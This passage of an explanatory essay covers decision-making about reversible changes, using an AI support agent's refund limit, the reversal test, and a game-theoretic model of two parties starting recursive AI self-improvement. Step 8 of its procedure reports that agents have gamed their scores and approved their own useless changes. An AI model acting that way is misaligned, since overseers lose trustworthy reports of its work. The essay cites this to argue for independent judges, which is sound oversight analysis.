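| Roll back | One third | −180 |
| Roll back | Half | −420 |
| Keep the habit | All | −180 |

If half the harm continues, rolling back is worse than keeping the habit, because the company gives up 60 cases a month to prevent harm equivalent to only 45. Before a company adopts a change because it can be reversed, it should find out how much harm reversing it would prevent. It should be especially careful with changes that make later changes harder to reverse, such as deleting the records staff would use to rebuild the old version.

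### Bias towards the present state

Apparent caution can also be a bias toward keeping things as they are. In one well-known experiment, students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random and could then swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord worried that the same bias affects judgements about human enhancement, and in *The Reversal Test* (2006) they proposed a way to detect it.

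The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Suppose the support agent may approve refunds of up to £50 without asking a person, and staff think raising the limit to £60 would do more harm than good. The evaluator then asks whether they would lower it to £40. If they reject that too, they are implying that £50 is about the best limit, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may prefer £50 only because it is the present limit.

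The company may have a good reason to keep the limit at £50. It may have tried several limits and found that £50 worked best, or any change may confuse customers. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, partly to account for the disruption of switching. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe genetic treatment would raise it by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless people reverse the treatment. Anyone who would not reverse it seems to accept that the higher level is better, and needs a special reason to oppose the treatment if there had never been a chemical.

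One objection is that preferring what already exists can be reasonable. G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve particular valuable things even when we could replace them with slightly better ones, and in 2015 Jacob Nebel used a similar idea to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. The runner may want to keep her present friends without believing they are the best she could have. The objection seems good for friendships and perhaps for a person's character, but not for a refund limit.

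The test is also of little use for changes that have no opposite. The runner can train more or less, but joining the squad has no opposite. Even where the test applies, it doesn't show which direction is better. An agent with a hundred settings is unlikely to have all of them at their best values, yet most random changes to it could still do harm. Someone who is clueless about both directions passes the test, since she never claimed that both would be worse.

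Developers may be biased the other way, towards changes they have worked on. To check for this, the company could ask staff to imagine that the agent already had the new habit, then ask whether they would pay to replace it with the old one.

### When someone else may go first

A decision maker may also face another party considering the same change. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two parties, such as companies or countries, that each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which in turn builds a better one. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage *r* to both parties. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with the first party's listed first.

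| | Second party starts | Second party holds off |
|---|---|---|
| First party starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| First party holds off | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does. At *r* = 3/4 this creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains 1/4 by starting, so both start and end up with −1/2, although both would have got 0 if neither had started.

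At *r* = 1/4 both parties still start, but each ends up with +1/2, so there is no dilemma. At *r* = 3/2 a party loses more than it gains by starting, so neither has a reason to start. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

Each of these payoffs covers only one party. Net impact includes the damage to both, so in this version each start changes the total by 1 − 2*r*, or −1/2 when *r* is 3/4. An evaluator who measures net impact would advise against starting, even though it benefits the party that starts.

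The damage may not add up, however. Perhaps any such process would ruin both parties, or none would, and a second process makes no difference. Each party then gets 1 − *r* if both start, and the other payoffs stay the same. At *r* = 3/2 they are:

| | Second party starts | Second party holds off |
|---|---|---|
| First party starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| First party holds off | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

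Now each party does best to hold off if the other holds off, but loses less by starting if the other starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these numbers, a party does better on average by starting if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start, so a little distrust can bring about the worse result.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, because the house will burn down or not whatever the second tenant does. He finds it odd that they would both end up lighting candles, since not lighting them is the natural default, and suggests they might have drifted into it after years of lighting small, safe ones. Similarly, AI companies may expect one another to keep going simply because everyone always has.

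The example also raises the pre-emption problem again. If the other party has already started, your starting does no further damage and has a net impact of +1. The same is true for the other party, yet if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. An evaluator should therefore assess the two decisions jointly as well as individually.

The two games also need different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, each party wants to hold off if it trusts the other to do so, so credible inspections might be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party would still gain by breaking the agreement, so penalties are needed as well. Neither remedy is certain to work if the parties disagree about the danger, because a party that puts *r* at 1/4 will want to start regardless of what the other does.

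Conitzer thinks the truth about the damage probably lies between his two versions, and he treats a clear decision to start as a convenient simplification. His larger doubt is whether anyone can estimate *r*. In October 2026 he joined a working group, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had quite different outcomes in mind. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the choice depends on the danger than for making the choice.

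### A procedure for deciding

An evaluator who has to decide anyway can work through eight steps. Nobody has tested them together, so the case for the procedure as a whole is a judgement, but evidence supports several of its parts. For the refund habit, the company would proceed like this:

1. **Fixed limits.** It rejects any version that reveals a customer's address in testing, or does anything else on its short list of forbidden acts. What goes on the list is a moral judgement, while tests provide some evidence of whether a version keeps to it.
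2. **Baseline.** It compares the new agent with the old instructions running on the same website with similar customers. Choosing this comparison is a judgement about which question matters, but running the old version supplies the figures.
3. **Range of totals.** The total is +1,440 if nobody exploits the habit, zero if false complaints do harm worth 80 cases a month from month 7, and −180 if they do harm worth 90. Records of similar changes should determine which figures are realistic. The harm weight and discount factor are mostly judgements. Effects that nobody can estimate go on a separate list with the reasons on each side.
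4. **Limited trial.** It tries the habit in one region, with a cap on refunds, for longer than it expects customers to need to find the trick. The trial produces evidence, but how much risk to impose on those customers is a judgement.
5. **Warning signs.** Before the trial, it writes down what would worry it, such as refund questions from customers who have no complaint. If a sign predicted harm after earlier changes, there is evidence for using it. Otherwise it is an informed guess.
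6. **Review dates.** It checks the results in months 3, 6, 9 and 12, and compares the current agent with the original one each time. How quickly past harms appeared is evidence for the spacing. For a new kind of change, the company has to guess.
7. **Rollback conditions.** It decides in advance how much harm would end the trial, and withdraws the habit from a few customers first to see how much of the harm stops. With the figures above, a full rollback is better than keeping the habit only if less than a third of the harm would continue. The threshold is a judgement, and the partial withdrawal tests whether rolling back works.
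8. **A judge other than the agent.** Someone who gains nothing from the change decides whether to keep it, using tests that the agent can't edit. The evidence for this step is fairly strong, since agents have gamed their scores and approved their own useless changes. Choosing whom to trust is still a judgement.

If the range still includes both gains and losses after the trial, the company can reasonably continue in small steps with changes it can undo. It should hold off on changes that it can't undo and that could do great harm, unless waiting is also dangerous, as it is for a patient who will die without an untested treatment.

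The runner can use the same steps with less arithmetic. She could live with the squad for a month before giving up her flat, and set a date to decide. Her values may start to shift during that month, so before she moves in she should give a friend outside the squad a list of what she would not give up for racing, and ask the friend to go through it with her on that date.
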